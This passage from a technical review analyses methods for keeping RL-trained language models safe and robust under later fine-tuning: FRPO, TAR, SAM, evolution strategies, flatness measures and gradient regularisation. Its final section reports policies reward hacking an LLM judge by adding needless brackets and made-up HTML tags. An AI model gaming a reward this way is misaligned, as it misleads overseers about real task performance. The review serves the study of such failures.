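FRPO learns about bad responses only by sampling them. If a model fails on 1 per cent of its responses to a prompt, 92 per cent of groups of eight responses contain no failure. All eight rewards are then equal, so every coefficient is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

Even when a sample includes a failure, the estimate gives it too little weight. For policy A at λ = 0.2, the exact objective gives the failing response 60 times the average weight. A plain estimate from eight responses cannot give any of them more than 8 times the average, and in a group with one failure it gives that failure 7.6 times. The jackknife raises this to 14, which helps to explain why omitting it made models less robust, but 14 is still far below 60. The jackknife also corrects only part of the error in the estimated entropic risk. Averaged over many groups,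 the estimate is 0.954 without the jackknife and 0.927 with it, while the true value is 0.819.

Repetition partly compensates for this. Two passes through 1,000 harmful prompts with eight responses each produce 16,000 responses, so a failure that occurs once in a thousand responses on every prompt would appear about sixteen times, but one that occurs once in a million would probably never appear. Continuous rewards, such as Sabbaghi and colleagues' safety score, which can take intermediate values between 0 and 1, also help because a slightly evasive or slightly too detailed answer can lose a little reward and provide a signal well before an outright failure does.

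The KL ball permits a large change on a narrow set of prompts, because the average KL can still be tiny, and sampling cannot find the failures such a change could cause. FRPO's guarantee is about an exact expectation over all responses, but the algorithm approximates it only where failures are common enough to appear in the samples. Larger groups or a deliberate search for bad responses would be the obvious ways to catch rarer failures.

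### Whole responses and single tokens

In the derivation, y is a complete response and ρ limits the KL at that level. The algorithm works with tokens and averages the probability ratios of a response's tokens, whereas the exact formula multiplies them. The range of 0.02 to 0.3 is also per token.

This matters because the theory is so sensitive to it. According to the approximation above, the best λ is the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ). Sabbaghi and colleagues report standard deviations of roughly 0.05 in the safety experiments and 0.5 in mathematics, and the best values of λ were 0.2 and 2 respectively. Both pairs give ρ = 0.031, which is within the range measured per token, so the theory appears to fit the results very well.

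The formula roughly predicts how λ scales with the spread of the reward, but not the size of λ itself. If the radius is unchanged, a reward with ten times the spread should need ten times the λ, which is about what the experiments found on a coarse grid of values. However, a KL of 0.031 per token adds up to about 6 over a response of 200 tokens, and with that radius the formula gives λ = 0.014 for safety and 0.14 for mathematics. In the maths table, the two settings on either side of 0.14 retained 5 to 10 points less than λ = 2, and for safety, values below 0.2 also did worse. The formula thus predicts the observed λ only if the radius is set to the per-token KL, when the theory calls for the KL over the whole response.

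Taken literally, the ball is also too large to be of much use. A response of 230 tokens at 0.02 per token, the bottom of the measured range, has a KL of 4.6, which is enough for the adversary to turn a 1 per cent failure rate into certainty. At 0.3 per token, 16 tokens are enough. In the worst case over such a ball, nearly any model can lose nearly all its reward, so the ranking between models depends on failures far too rare to sample. In practice, FRPO uses a much milder λ, which corresponds to an adversary with far less freedom than a fine-tuned model has.

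### Later training is not an adversary

A mild λ can suffice, presumably because most of the KL from fine-tuning comes from learning the new task, and the side effect on safety is usually harmful but limited. *NeST* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 53.8 per cent of the time on average against ten models that developers had fine-tuned for other purposes, compared with 44.5 per cent for the original models. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can also have good side effects, improving a model's abilities or stopping it from refusing too much.

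Sabbaghi and colleagues would answer that the developer of a base model does not know which fine-tuning will follow, and that a bound over the whole neighbourhood covers all of it. They also reduce the pessimism by choosing λ from the result of an actual fine-tuning run. This is good engineering, but the radius then describes how far typical fine-tuning moves the old reward, and a λ tuned on Alpaca offers no assurance against data that move it much further. Alpaca, GSM8K and UltraFeedback are all ordinary data. A harder test would follow *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), which studies the reuse of safety pretraining in other models and replaces a fraction of the GSM8K examples with unsafe questions and answers.

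The ball also differs from real fine-tuning in the prompts over which the KL is measured. FRPO averages it over its own training prompts, such as harmful requests, whereas whoever fine-tunes the model controls it only on the new task, if at all. *RL's Razor* found that KL on the new task determines how much a model forgets. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* disputes that controlling it there helps in practice. In its experiments, GRPO's KL penalty did little to prevent forgetting and could make new tasks harder to learn, and it argues that the constraint has to apply to prompts from the earlier tasks. If so, FRPO's ball is defined over the right prompts, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't enforce it. The evidence that models stay inside the ball is empirical. Sabbaghi and colleagues measured the KL on safety prompts during the Alpaca run, and it rose steadily without jumping.

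LoRA may partly enforce the KL constraint. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives an upper limit on the KL for a simplified one-layer network. The limit depends on the rank, which is the number of independent directions in which LoRA can change a weight matrix.

### Protection before, during and after fine-tuning

FRPO is one of several methods that prepare a model in advance. Another, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and trains against it. This is closer to a true worst case than anything FRPO computes, but it takes much more compute. In Sabbaghi and colleagues' comparison, the loss of a Llama model with TAR rose suddenly when the Alpaca training began, and the model fitted the data less well than the FRPO model did. After training on GSM8K, it had lost its general abilities.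 Its harmfulness score also fell, because it could no longer write useful answers, including harmful ones. This loss of ability may be acceptable in a defence against attackers, but not in a model that other people are supposed to build on.

Another method, representation rerouting, trains the model to produce incoherent output on unsafe requests. After the Alpaca run, FRPO had the highest refusal rate on HarmBench of all the models compared and matched the rerouted Llama model on StrongREJECT. On Mistral, FRPO did better than rerouting. The models in the Llama comparisons differ in both method and underlying model, so the comparisons between GRPO and FRPO from the same starting point are stronger evidence.

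Plain preference training can also do well. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a reward model, had the lowest attack success rate in most of the settings that *When Do Model Internals Help?* tested, both before and after harmless fine-tuning, although fine-tuning sometimes raised its rate considerably. A method that starts out very safe can lose more safety than another and still end up safer, which is a reason to report the final attack success rate as well as the increase.

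Replay mixes examples of the old task into the fine-tuning data. According to *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, including safety examples in this way has become common practice. A related method from computer vision adds a reward for retaining old tasks. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), that reward and a change to how training normalises advantages cut forgetting on a series of image classification tasks from 18.1 to 6.5 per cent and raised accuracy from 76.8 to 84.5. Sabbaghi and colleagues object that such methods protect a model only if the person fine-tuning it uses them. Replay is the more direct remedy for a company that fine-tunes its own models, but the publisher of an open model cannot make sure that others use it.

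A third option is to repair the model after fine-tuning. The *NeST* method finds groups of safety-related neurons in the base model and briefly retrains the same groups in the fine-tuned model, which restored safety in all the models tested. This again requires access to the model after users have received it. These methods can be combined, so a publisher could use FRPO and also advise its users to replay safety data.

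The method most similar to FRPO is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which also searches for a solution whose neighbours are good. SAM's neighbourhood is a ball in parameter space, so it limits the size of an optimiser's step but doesn't limit the resulting change in behaviour.

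## Seeking flat regions of parameter space

SAM is one of several methods that evaluate a policy by the returns around its weights. They search for flat regions, where a step of a given length lowers the return only a little. Near a smooth maximum, the size of this drop depends on the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes along a direction. A step of length d in a direction with curvature h lowers the return by about ½hd². A network with n weights has n perpendicular directions, with curvatures h₁ to hₙ, whose drops in return add up.

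Random noise with a standard deviation of σ in every weight therefore lowers the return on average by

½σ² (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ),

while the worst step of length ρ lowers it by

½ρ² × (the largest h).

The average depends on the sum of the curvatures and the worst case only on the largest one, so the policy that does best on average may not do best in the worst case. Suppose two policies with 1,000 weights each sit at peaks with the same nominal return. Peak A has a curvature of 100 in one direction and none in the others, while peak B has a curvature of 1 in every direction.

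| | Peak A | Peak B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of curvatures | 100 | 1,000 |
| Largest curvature | 100 | 1 |
| Average loss, noise of 0.01 in each weight | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Worst loss, one step of the same typical length (0.316) | 5 | 0.05 |

On average, the noise reduces A's reward by a tenth as much as B's, but the worst-case perturbation reduces A's reward by 100 times as much as B's. A loses more reward than B in only about 0.16 per cent of draws, when the noise points unusually far along the steep direction.

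Fine-tuning reduces A's reward more than B's if over 1 per cent of the step's squared length lies in the steep direction. The average for a random step is 0.1 per cent, so even a modest tendency to follow the steep direction makes B the better choice.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

SAM approximates the worst case with one extra gradient per update. It computes the gradient at the current weights θ and moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that lowers the return fastest. It then computes a second gradient at this worse point, goes back to θ and applies the second gradient.

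A ridge with a constant return along its top, but sides that get steeper towards one end, illustrates why SAM leads to flatter regions. If u is the position along the ridge and v is the distance from its top, the return is 1 − ½h(u)v². The ordinary gradient is zero on top of the ridge, so it does not move the policy towards the flatter end. SAM takes its gradient a distance ρ down the side, where the return depends on u, so its gradient points partly towards the flatter end. With v = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, the gradient along the ridge is about ten thousand times as large as in ordinary training.

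The push exists only because the curvature changes along the ridge. On a peak with constant curvature, SAM and ordinary training have the same maximum.

SAM's objective is a worst case, but in practice SAM may behave more as if it optimised an average. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, cite theory that SAM reduces the largest curvature when it computes gradients on the whole dataset, but reduces the sum of the curvatures when it uses one example at a time. In the simplest case, the loss on one example curves in only one direction, so its largest curvature equals the sum of its curvatures, and averaging over examples gives the sum for the whole dataset. SAM with small batches could then prefer peak A, even though its worst case is much worse than the other peak's. The theory concerns supervised training, and it is unclear how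 far it applies to the noisy gradients of reinforcement learning.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies, which Nisioti and colleagues found to have wider neighbourhoods than PPO in control tasks, optimise the average return of noisy copies of the network. Each round scores the copies, then moves the network's weights by a sum of the noise vectors in which those that scored well count for more. The method doesn't backpropagate gradients through the network. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every weight, the average return near a smooth peak is the return at the centre minus ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures. With σ = 0.01, peak B would have to be more than 0.045 higher than peak A to have the higher average return.

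Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, stressed that this differs from estimating a gradient with tiny perturbations, which improves only the policy at the centre. One of their two-dimensional test landscapes was a hill with a hole of zero reward in place of its top. With a large σ, the method placed the centre of its population in the middle of the hole, because most of the noisy copies landed on the high ground around it. The average reward was high, but the policy at the centre, which a designer would normally deploy, earned nothing. The max-min criterion rules out this failure because the unperturbed policy is part of its own neighbourhood.

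In their main experiment, they trained a simulated humanoid to walk, using a network of about 167,000 weights. They compared evolution strategies with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that limits the KL divergence of each update, and with a genetic algorithm, which also adds noise to the weights but keeps the best individual copies instead of averaging. They took ten policies from each method, all with returns of about 6,000, and made 1,000 noisy versions of each. Each policy's robustness score was the median return of its noisy versions divided by its original return.

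Evolution strategies scored significantly higher than both alternatives (p < 0.01). TRPO scored higher than the genetic algorithm, even when the genetic algorithm's policies were tested with only the much smaller noise used in their training. Training with noise is therefore not enough to make a policy robust to it. The genetic algorithm selects the best noisy copies, which rewards lucky individuals, whereas evolution strategies average over the copies and so count the failures too.

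The test is limited because it used noise of the same size as in the training of the evolution strategies, and because a median does not depend on how bad the worst neighbours are. Noise of a fixed size also does less harm to a policy with large weights, so part of the difference could come from the scale of the weights. Nisioti and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison by measuring the noise relative to the weights.

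*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) objects that the two methods become the same as the number of weights grows, and that both approximate the ordinary gradient when σ is small enough. The second point follows from the formula, since the curvature term shrinks with σ². How small σ must be depends on the task, and the humanoid results suggest that 0.02 was not small enough.

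Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that the method can search the billions of weights in a language model, which researchers had long assumed it could not do. They used only 30 noisy copies of the model per round. Each copy always chose its most probable token, so differences in reward came from the weights and not from sampling. They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target.

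| Model | Before training | Best of PPO and GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |

The large leads reported for evolution strategies over GRPO may not be reliable. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) finds the method within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO and suggests that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation explain the disagreement.

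That paper also found that evolution strategies damage what the model already knew. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) summarises the explanation as larger updates that change more of the weights. This doesn't contradict the humanoid result, which concerns the neighbours of the policy that evolution strategies find, whereas the damage concerns the neighbours of the original model. Evolution strategies may find a policy whose neighbours do well on the new reward and still move the model so far that it loses its old abilities. Since the loss grows with the square of the distance, doubling the step increases it as much as quadrupling the curvature.

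*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* also cites evidence that the return of language models curves in only a few directions during fine-tuning. This would help explain why 30 copies are enough, but it would also make such models resemble peak A, where averaging penalises the steep direction only lightly.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which reduces the computation needed for the noise by building it for each weight matrix from two thin matrices. Each perturbation then covers only a tiny subset of the possible directions. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate that this adds only 0.098 per cent to the sampling variance at a width of 4,096, for a locally linear reward. The noise in each weight keeps the same variance and stays uncorrelated with the noise in the others. Near a smooth peak, the average loss depends on no other property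 of the noise, so EGGROLL penalises the same sum of curvatures. Kaya and Hashemi also propose an estimator that needs one evaluation per noise direction instead of two. Given equal time, it improved on EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. These results concern how well the models learn. Language models trained this way may plausibly also keep their reward when their weights change slightly, but that needs a separate test.

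### From flat weights to robust actions

A robot's designer usually cares less about noise in the weights than about slipping motors or an unexpected load. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, try to connect the two with a theorem. They call a maximum E-flat if the return stays exactly the same for every weight change of length up to E. A policy is Δ-action robust if its return stays the same for every shift of its actions of size up to Δ. The theorem states that an E-flat maximum is Δ-action robust, with

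Δ ≤ ‖J‖E + a term of order E²,

where J, the Jacobian, gives the change in the average action per unit of change in each weight, and ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a step.

The proof assumes a Gaussian policy, which samples each action from a bell curve with a fixed spread and a mean that the network computes. A small weight change ε shifts this mean by about Jε. Because the spread is fixed, this is the same as adding Jε to every action, so if the weight change doesn't change the return, adding Jε to every action doesn't either.

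This shows only that the policy is robust to the shifts that small weight changes can produce. The inequality limits the size of those shifts to ‖J‖E, but it doesn't show that small weight changes can produce every shift of that size. Suppose a robot has two motors and a single weight, which controls the first motor. If the first motor has no effect on the reward, the return is flat in the weight, yet a slight push on the second motor could still send the robot off a cliff. An adversary can also push left in one state and right in the next, a pattern that a single weight change may be unable to produce. A large network can produce many more patterns than this robot, so robustness to every shift of size ‖J‖E may roughly hold in practice, but the proof does not establish it.

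Lee and Yoon describe the extension to changed dynamics and rewards as informal. A weaker motor acts like a shift in the action, but a slippery floor may not correspond to any small shift. The simplest guarantee for changed rewards does not depend on flatness. If the reward changes by at most c at every step, the return of any policy changes by at most c/(1 − γ).

The experiments are stronger than the theory. Lee and Yoon added SAM to PPO and compared it with plain PPO and with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains a second network to disturb the robot. They ran five seeds per method and tested each policy 100 times. The table gives the average return without and with the perturbation.

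| Perturbation | Robot | PPO | RARL | PPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise of 0.2 | Half-cheetah | 4,758 / 1,469 | 4,996 / 3,412 | 6,523 / 4,949 |
| | Hopper | 3,217 / 1,467 | 2,819 / 1,645 | 3,766 / 2,312 |
| | Walker | 4,883 / 607 | 4,020 / 764 | 5,129 / 2,033 |
| Torso 20% heavier | Half-cheetah | 4,837 / 3,865 | 6,561 / 6,016 | 6,562 / 6,210 |
| | Hopper | 3,215 / 1,556 | 3,136 / 3,078 | 3,499 / 3,508 |
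| | Walker | 4,957 / 782 | 4,393 / 4,343 | 5,205 / 5,284 |

SAM produced the highest return in every row, with and without the perturbation. Better training accounts for part of this, as it did for the methods of Tessler and colleagues and of Nie and colleagues. On the half-cheetah under action noise, SAM and RARL lost almost the same amount, 1,574 and 1,584, and SAM stayed ahead because it began 1,500 points higher. The gain in robustness is much clearer against plain PPO, since SAM kept 76 per cent of its return and PPO kept 31 per cent. The averages are somewhat uncertain, because RARL's unperturbed return on the half-cheetah is 4,996 in one test and 6,561 in the other, although the conditions should be identical.

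Lee and Yoon also trained with random noise in the reward and then tested without it. The walker's return fell from 4,780 to 2,204 under PPO and from 5,120 to 4,226 with SAM. The noise averaged zero, so the true objective did not change. This is evidence that SAM learns better from noisy rewards, but the experiment did not test rewards that are wrong in a consistent direction.

The measured curvatures only partly support flatness as the explanation. SAM reduced the largest curvature from 15,193 to 276 for the half-cheetah and from 7,240 to 272 for the walker, but only from 131 to 81 for the hopper. Yet the hopper became much more robust to a heavier torso, while the half-cheetah, whose curvature fell most, gained less in that test. SAM may also help in ways that the largest curvature doesn't measure.

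The radius ρ needs tuning. For the hopper, 0.01 worked best, values of 0.005 and below added little, and 0.05 and above made training unstable. Computing the second gradient increased the time per iteration by 20 to 77 per cent, depending on the robot.

### Flatness in language models

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) applies SAM to language models that learn from automatically checked answers, aiming to preserve variety in their solutions. GRPO tends to make a few correct solutions very likely and to suppress the rarer ones, so a trained model may solve more problems on its first try but fewer when it has hundreds of tries.

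SAM counteracts this through the second gradient. If s is the gradient of a response's log-probability and g the overall GRPO gradient, SAM multiplies the response's advantage by approximately

1 − ρ (s · g)/‖g‖.

SAM gives less weight to a response that the ordinary update would already make much more likely, because the product s · g is large and positive. It suppresses a wrong response somewhat more strongly when the update would make that response less likely, because the product is negative. The paper proves that this reduces concentration over a whole training run, assuming the higher-order terms stay small enough.

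Flat-RLVR typically takes a SAM step only once every five or ten updates. It also adjusts the radius to the difficulty of the prompt and subtracts the average from each gradient. These additions make it harder to attribute the results to SAM alone. The table compares GRPO with Flat-RLVR. Pass@256 is the percentage of problems for which at least one of 256 responses is right, and the mathematics scores are averages over five benchmarks.

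| Model and task | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, flat | Pass@256, GRPO | Pass@256, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 15.6 | 15.2 | 64.8 ± 3.7 | 67.3 ± 3.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 6.5 | 6.5 | 48.4 ± 0.4 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 18.5 | 18.2 | 59.4 ± 0.7 | 61.4 ± 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, code | 56.7 | 54.5 | 85.6 ± 0.9 | 89.6 ± 1.6 |

The intervals overlap in all the mathematics rows, but the differences are all in the same direction, as they are for two variants of GRPO that Kim and colleagues also tested. The code result is clearer, although the flat version's first-try accuracy was 2.2 points lower. The coding model had a Pass@256 of 91.5 before any training, so the flat version lost less of the original model's range but did not extend it.

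The mathematics benchmarks give indirect evidence about stability. After ordinary GRPO training, the model could no longer solve 6.3 per cent of the problems that the original Qwen model could solve, compared with 2.8 per cent for the flat version. The flat version therefore did less damage to the old policy during training. Kim and colleagues also added noise to the trained weights, which raised the GRPO loss on a fixed batch by 0.44 for the ordinary model and 0.06 for the flat one. That loss is a training signal and not the return, and a test of accuracy after further fine-tuning would be more informative.

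Watts and colleagues ran tests of this kind, but for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text before any reward training. They measured forgetting as the rise in the pretraining loss after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance d, the curvature formula predicts

forgetting ≈ ½ d² × (curvature in the direction of fine-tuning).

Since this direction is unknown during pretraining, Watts and colleagues used SAM to reduce curvature in general and found afterwards that it had fallen in the relevant direction. They trained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with SAM or with AdamW, the standard optimiser, and fine-tuned them on five datasets. They compared only models that had learned the new data equally well.

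With a 60-million-parameter model and the longest pretraining run, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 when the model had been pretrained with AdamW and by 0.1 when it had been pretrained with SAM. The gap grew with the length of pretraining. SAM also led to less forgetting when the two base models had the same pretraining loss, so undertraining alone does not explain the difference.

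A larger learning rate had a similar effect without computing an extra gradient. If the learning rate is η and the curvature is h, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom of a valley by 1 − ηh. When h is greater than 2/η, the distance grows, so training cannot settle in a valley that curves too sharply. The models that forgot least were trained with learning rates well above the best one for the base model itself.

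Using SAM throughout pretraining roughly doubles the computation. Using it only for the last tenth of training, when the learning rate falls, added about 10 per cent and kept much of the benefit. Watts and colleagues also took a fully trained model with 1 billion parameters and trained it on a further 50 billion tokens, with or without SAM. The SAM version initially scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks, 42.9 against 43.2, but it lost 31 per cent less performance after training on one mathematics dataset, 22 per cent less on another and 35 per cent less on general instructions. It also lost 40 per cent less when its weights were compressed to 4 bits. The paper is inconsistent about the fourth dataset, on music. It first reports an improvement on all four datasets, then concludes that there was none on music.

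In Flat-RLVR, a SAM step took 90.56 seconds and an ordinary step took 90.17. The difference is small because generating and checking responses takes most of the time. SAM's extra computation is therefore hardly an objection to using it in the reward training of language models, though it is a serious one in pretraining. However, Watts and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning and compression, so it is not known whether a flatter base model keeps more of its abilities under reward training.

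### The same policy with different weights

The main objection to flatness is that it depends on how a network expresses its policy. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows this for networks of rectifiers, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a rectifier's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next by 10 leaves the policy unchanged. But the curvature falls by a factor of 100 in the first layer and rises by the same factor in the second.

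For example, a network with two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, might multiply positive inputs by θ₁θ₂. It gives the same outputs with θ₁ = 10 and θ₂ = 0.1 as with both weights equal to 1. Lowering θ₂ by 0.1 reduces the output by a tenth if both weights start at 1, but to zero if they start at 10 and 0.1. Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling weights in this way can make the largest curvature at almost any minimum arbitrarily large. They also prove that the region of nearly constant loss around every minimum has infinite volume, so measuring flatness by volume doesn't distinguish between minima.

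They challenged the claim that models at flat minima predict well on new data. Rescaling can change flatness without changing those predictions, so flatness alone cannot explain them. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) adds that in synthetic tasks both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly.

How much the objection matters for reward stability depends on the source of the perturbation. If noise of a fixed size is added to every weight, the version with weights 10 and 0.1 is more fragile, and its curvature correctly reflects this. That version is also more fragile under fine-tuning with Adam, a common optimiser that moves all weights by similar amounts. A step of 0.001 in θ₂ changes the output by 0.1 per cent in the first version and by 1 per cent in the second. But rounding errors in the usual number formats are proportional to the size of each weight,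 so rescaling barely changes their effect on the output.

The objection also doesn't undermine results that measured robustness directly. Lee and Yoon's robots kept walking with heavier torsos, and that result holds whatever the scale of the networks' weights. But the objection does cast doubt on curvature as the explanation, since a method could lower curvature partly by rescaling layers. The exact rescaling symmetry doesn't hold for the smooth activation function in their networks, although a more general change of variables can alter the curvature of any network.

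One reply is to scale the neighbourhood to the weights. Adaptive SAM limits each weight's change in proportion to its size, so the version with weights 1 and 1 and the version with weights 10 and 0.1 get equivalent neighbourhoods. Kim and colleagues scaled the noise in their flatness test in a similar way. But proportional changes never move a weight that is exactly zero. The robot at the fork had θ₂ = 0, so a purely proportional neighbourhood would leave out the most dangerous changes, those to θ₂, which made it miss the dock almost every time. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is another attempt to remove the dependence on scale.

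Fisher-based versions of SAM measure a step by how much it changes the output probabilities. For a small weight change δ, the KL between the old and new policies is about ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. Limiting this quantity gives approximately a KL ball, which does not depend on the units of the weights. For the robot at the fork, a change of 0.1 in θ₂ counts as much as a change of 1 in θ₁, because both have the same effect on its behaviour. The full matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, which is too many to store for a large network, so practical versions keep only the diagonal. This restores some of the dependence on how the policy is parameterised.

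FRPO defines the neighbourhood directly on the outputs, which removes the dependence completely. Dinh and colleagues point out that KL divergence stays the same when a model is reparameterised. But this neighbourhood still includes policies that fine-tuning would never reach. For compression, the developer knows the perturbation in advance, so they can compress the model and measure its return without defining either kind of neighbourhood.

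## Whether a stable reward is a correct reward

The methods described so far all evaluate nearby policies with the reward used to train the original policy. A high worst-case return or a gently curved peak shows that this reward stays high when the policy shifts, but not that it measures what the designers want. For example, a thermostat's reward may be stable around a policy that heats the room to 70 degrees, even though the people in it prefer 66.

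In reward hacking, a policy exploits errors in the proxy reward to raise it, while the true reward, which the designers care about, stays the same or falls. Reward hacking is in principle unrelated to stability, but two groups of researchers argue that hacks tend to lie on narrow peaks of the proxy reward. If so, searching for flat regions would avoid many of them.

### From a flat maximum to an accurate proxy

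Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the argument in three steps. They train the policy to maximise

expected proxy reward − c‖∇J‖²,

where ∇J is the gradient of the expected proxy reward with respect to the weights and c sets the strength of the penalty.

The first step is that this penalty, called gradient regularisation, favours flat maxima. The gradient is zero at every smooth maximum, sharp or flat, so the penalty has its effect earlier, by steering training away from steep regions. The algorithm computes a gradient, moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, and computes a second gradient there. It then adds c/d times the change in gradient to the first gradient, where d sets the size of the move in the weights. In the mathematics experiments c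 and d were equal, so the update was just the second gradient, which makes the method SAM without its fixed step length.

The second step goes from weights to actions. As in Lee and Yoon's theorem, the policy draws each action from a bell curve around a mean. Call two actions a sharp pair if they are within a distance δ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. If the proxy's slope is at most G at the mean action and changes by at most M per unit of distance, it stays below K/δ out to a distance of

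r = (K/δ − G)/M.

Any sharp pair must therefore include an action farther than r from the mean, so the chance of drawing a sharp pair is at most twice the chance that a single action lies beyond r. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, M is 1 and K/δ is 0.5. If the slope at the mean is 0.2, r is three standard deviations and at most 0.5 per cent of draws are sharp pairs. If the slope is 0.4, r is one standard deviation and the upper bound rises to 63 per cent.

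Ackermann and colleagues derive a limit on G from the flatness of the maximum, but flatness contributes less to this limit than it seems to. They assume that small weight changes can shift the mean action in any direction. For a single prompt, the average proxy reward then has zero slope at any exact maximum, however sharply the peak curves, so flatness adds nothing to the limit. Flatness tells us more in real training, which stops short of an exact maximum.

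The third step assumes that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Two actions within δ of each other then differ in true reward by at most Lδ, so if K is larger than Lδ, every sharp pair is an error of the proxy. To measure such errors, Ackermann and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, the usual model of human preferences between two responses. A person prefers the first response with probability σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the difference in reward. The Bradley-Terry loss is the average of −ln of the probability that a reward model gave to the response the person chose. The proxy's loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

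2[σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² × (the probability of a sharp pair).

With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and one pair in ten sharp, the excess is at least 0.013. Pure guessing has a loss of 0.69.

This is only a lower limit on the proxy's error. Many sharp pairs prove that the proxy is inaccurate, but a proxy with none can still be inaccurate.

Language models meet few of these assumptions. They choose discrete tokens, so there is no bell curve and no obvious distance between responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in the model's internal representations, where responses with similar meanings should lie close together. A smooth true reward is then plausible for summaries but, as they acknowledge, much less plausible for mathematics, where one wrong digit makes an answer worthless. The penalty doesn't need a distance, so the researchers could still test it on language models.

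### Gradient norms and hacking in language models

The first test was a standard task, summarising Reddit posts. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges so that the true reward was known. They labelled pairs of summaries with the gold model, trained a second reward model on those labels, trained the policy with the second model, and scored the resulting policy with the gold model.

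The experiments used reference resets, which make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty at regular intervals, usually every 200 steps. In a run with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gradient norm jumped after each reset and fell once the reward had levelled off. Sharpness, measured as the largest drop in return among 32 random weight changes, fell with it, as did the Bradley-Terry loss. The theory predicts this pattern, but any three quantities that settle between resets would look much the same, even without a causal link.

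Resets raised the share of summaries that beat the reference summary from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent for this model. It also rose from 68.5 to 76.4 per cent for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 54.1 to 70.2 per cent for the smallest Qwen model, but fell from 82.5 to 82.0 per cent for a larger Qwen model.

A weaker KL penalty could explain the gains. Each round multiplies the reference probabilities by e^(r/β), so the best policy after i rounds is the same as with a single penalty of β/i. Ackermann and colleagues tested this explanation on the small Pythia model. Lowering β in stages worked better than keeping it fixed, but neither approach matched the resets. The path that training takes evidently matters, and flatness is one possible reason.

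The clearest results for the explicit penalty come from GSM8K, where the researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models with two kinds of reward. One was a rule that checks the answer. The other was a judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that is given the correct answer and scores the response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Training | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
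|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The 1.9 per cent figure reflects a collapse in the true reward. Without regularisation, models trained on the judge learned to get undeserved high scores by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. In the smaller model's run, the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, and the gradient norm increased as the reward hacking began.

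Compared with no regularisation, gradient regularisation added 3 to 4 points with the rule but 20 and 66 with the judge. This is good evidence that it reduces hacking in particular, because a general improvement in training should help about equally with both rewards. The KL penalty also prevented most of the larger model's collapse, so some of the benefit probably comes from restraining training in any way. The figures for the larger model come from single runs.

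The rule-based reward was also flawed, because it gave up to 3 points for formatting and only 2 for correctness. Without regularisation, the smaller model concentrated on formatting at the expense of accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues also describe a result on the MATH problems as hacking. On the hardest fifth of these problems, the model's accuracy started at 11.7 per cent. Without regularisation it peaked at 15.2 per cent and then fell to 14.3, while with regularisation it reached 16.2. Regularisation helped, but the drop without it looks more like ordinary forgetting than hacking, because the rule still rewarded correct answers.

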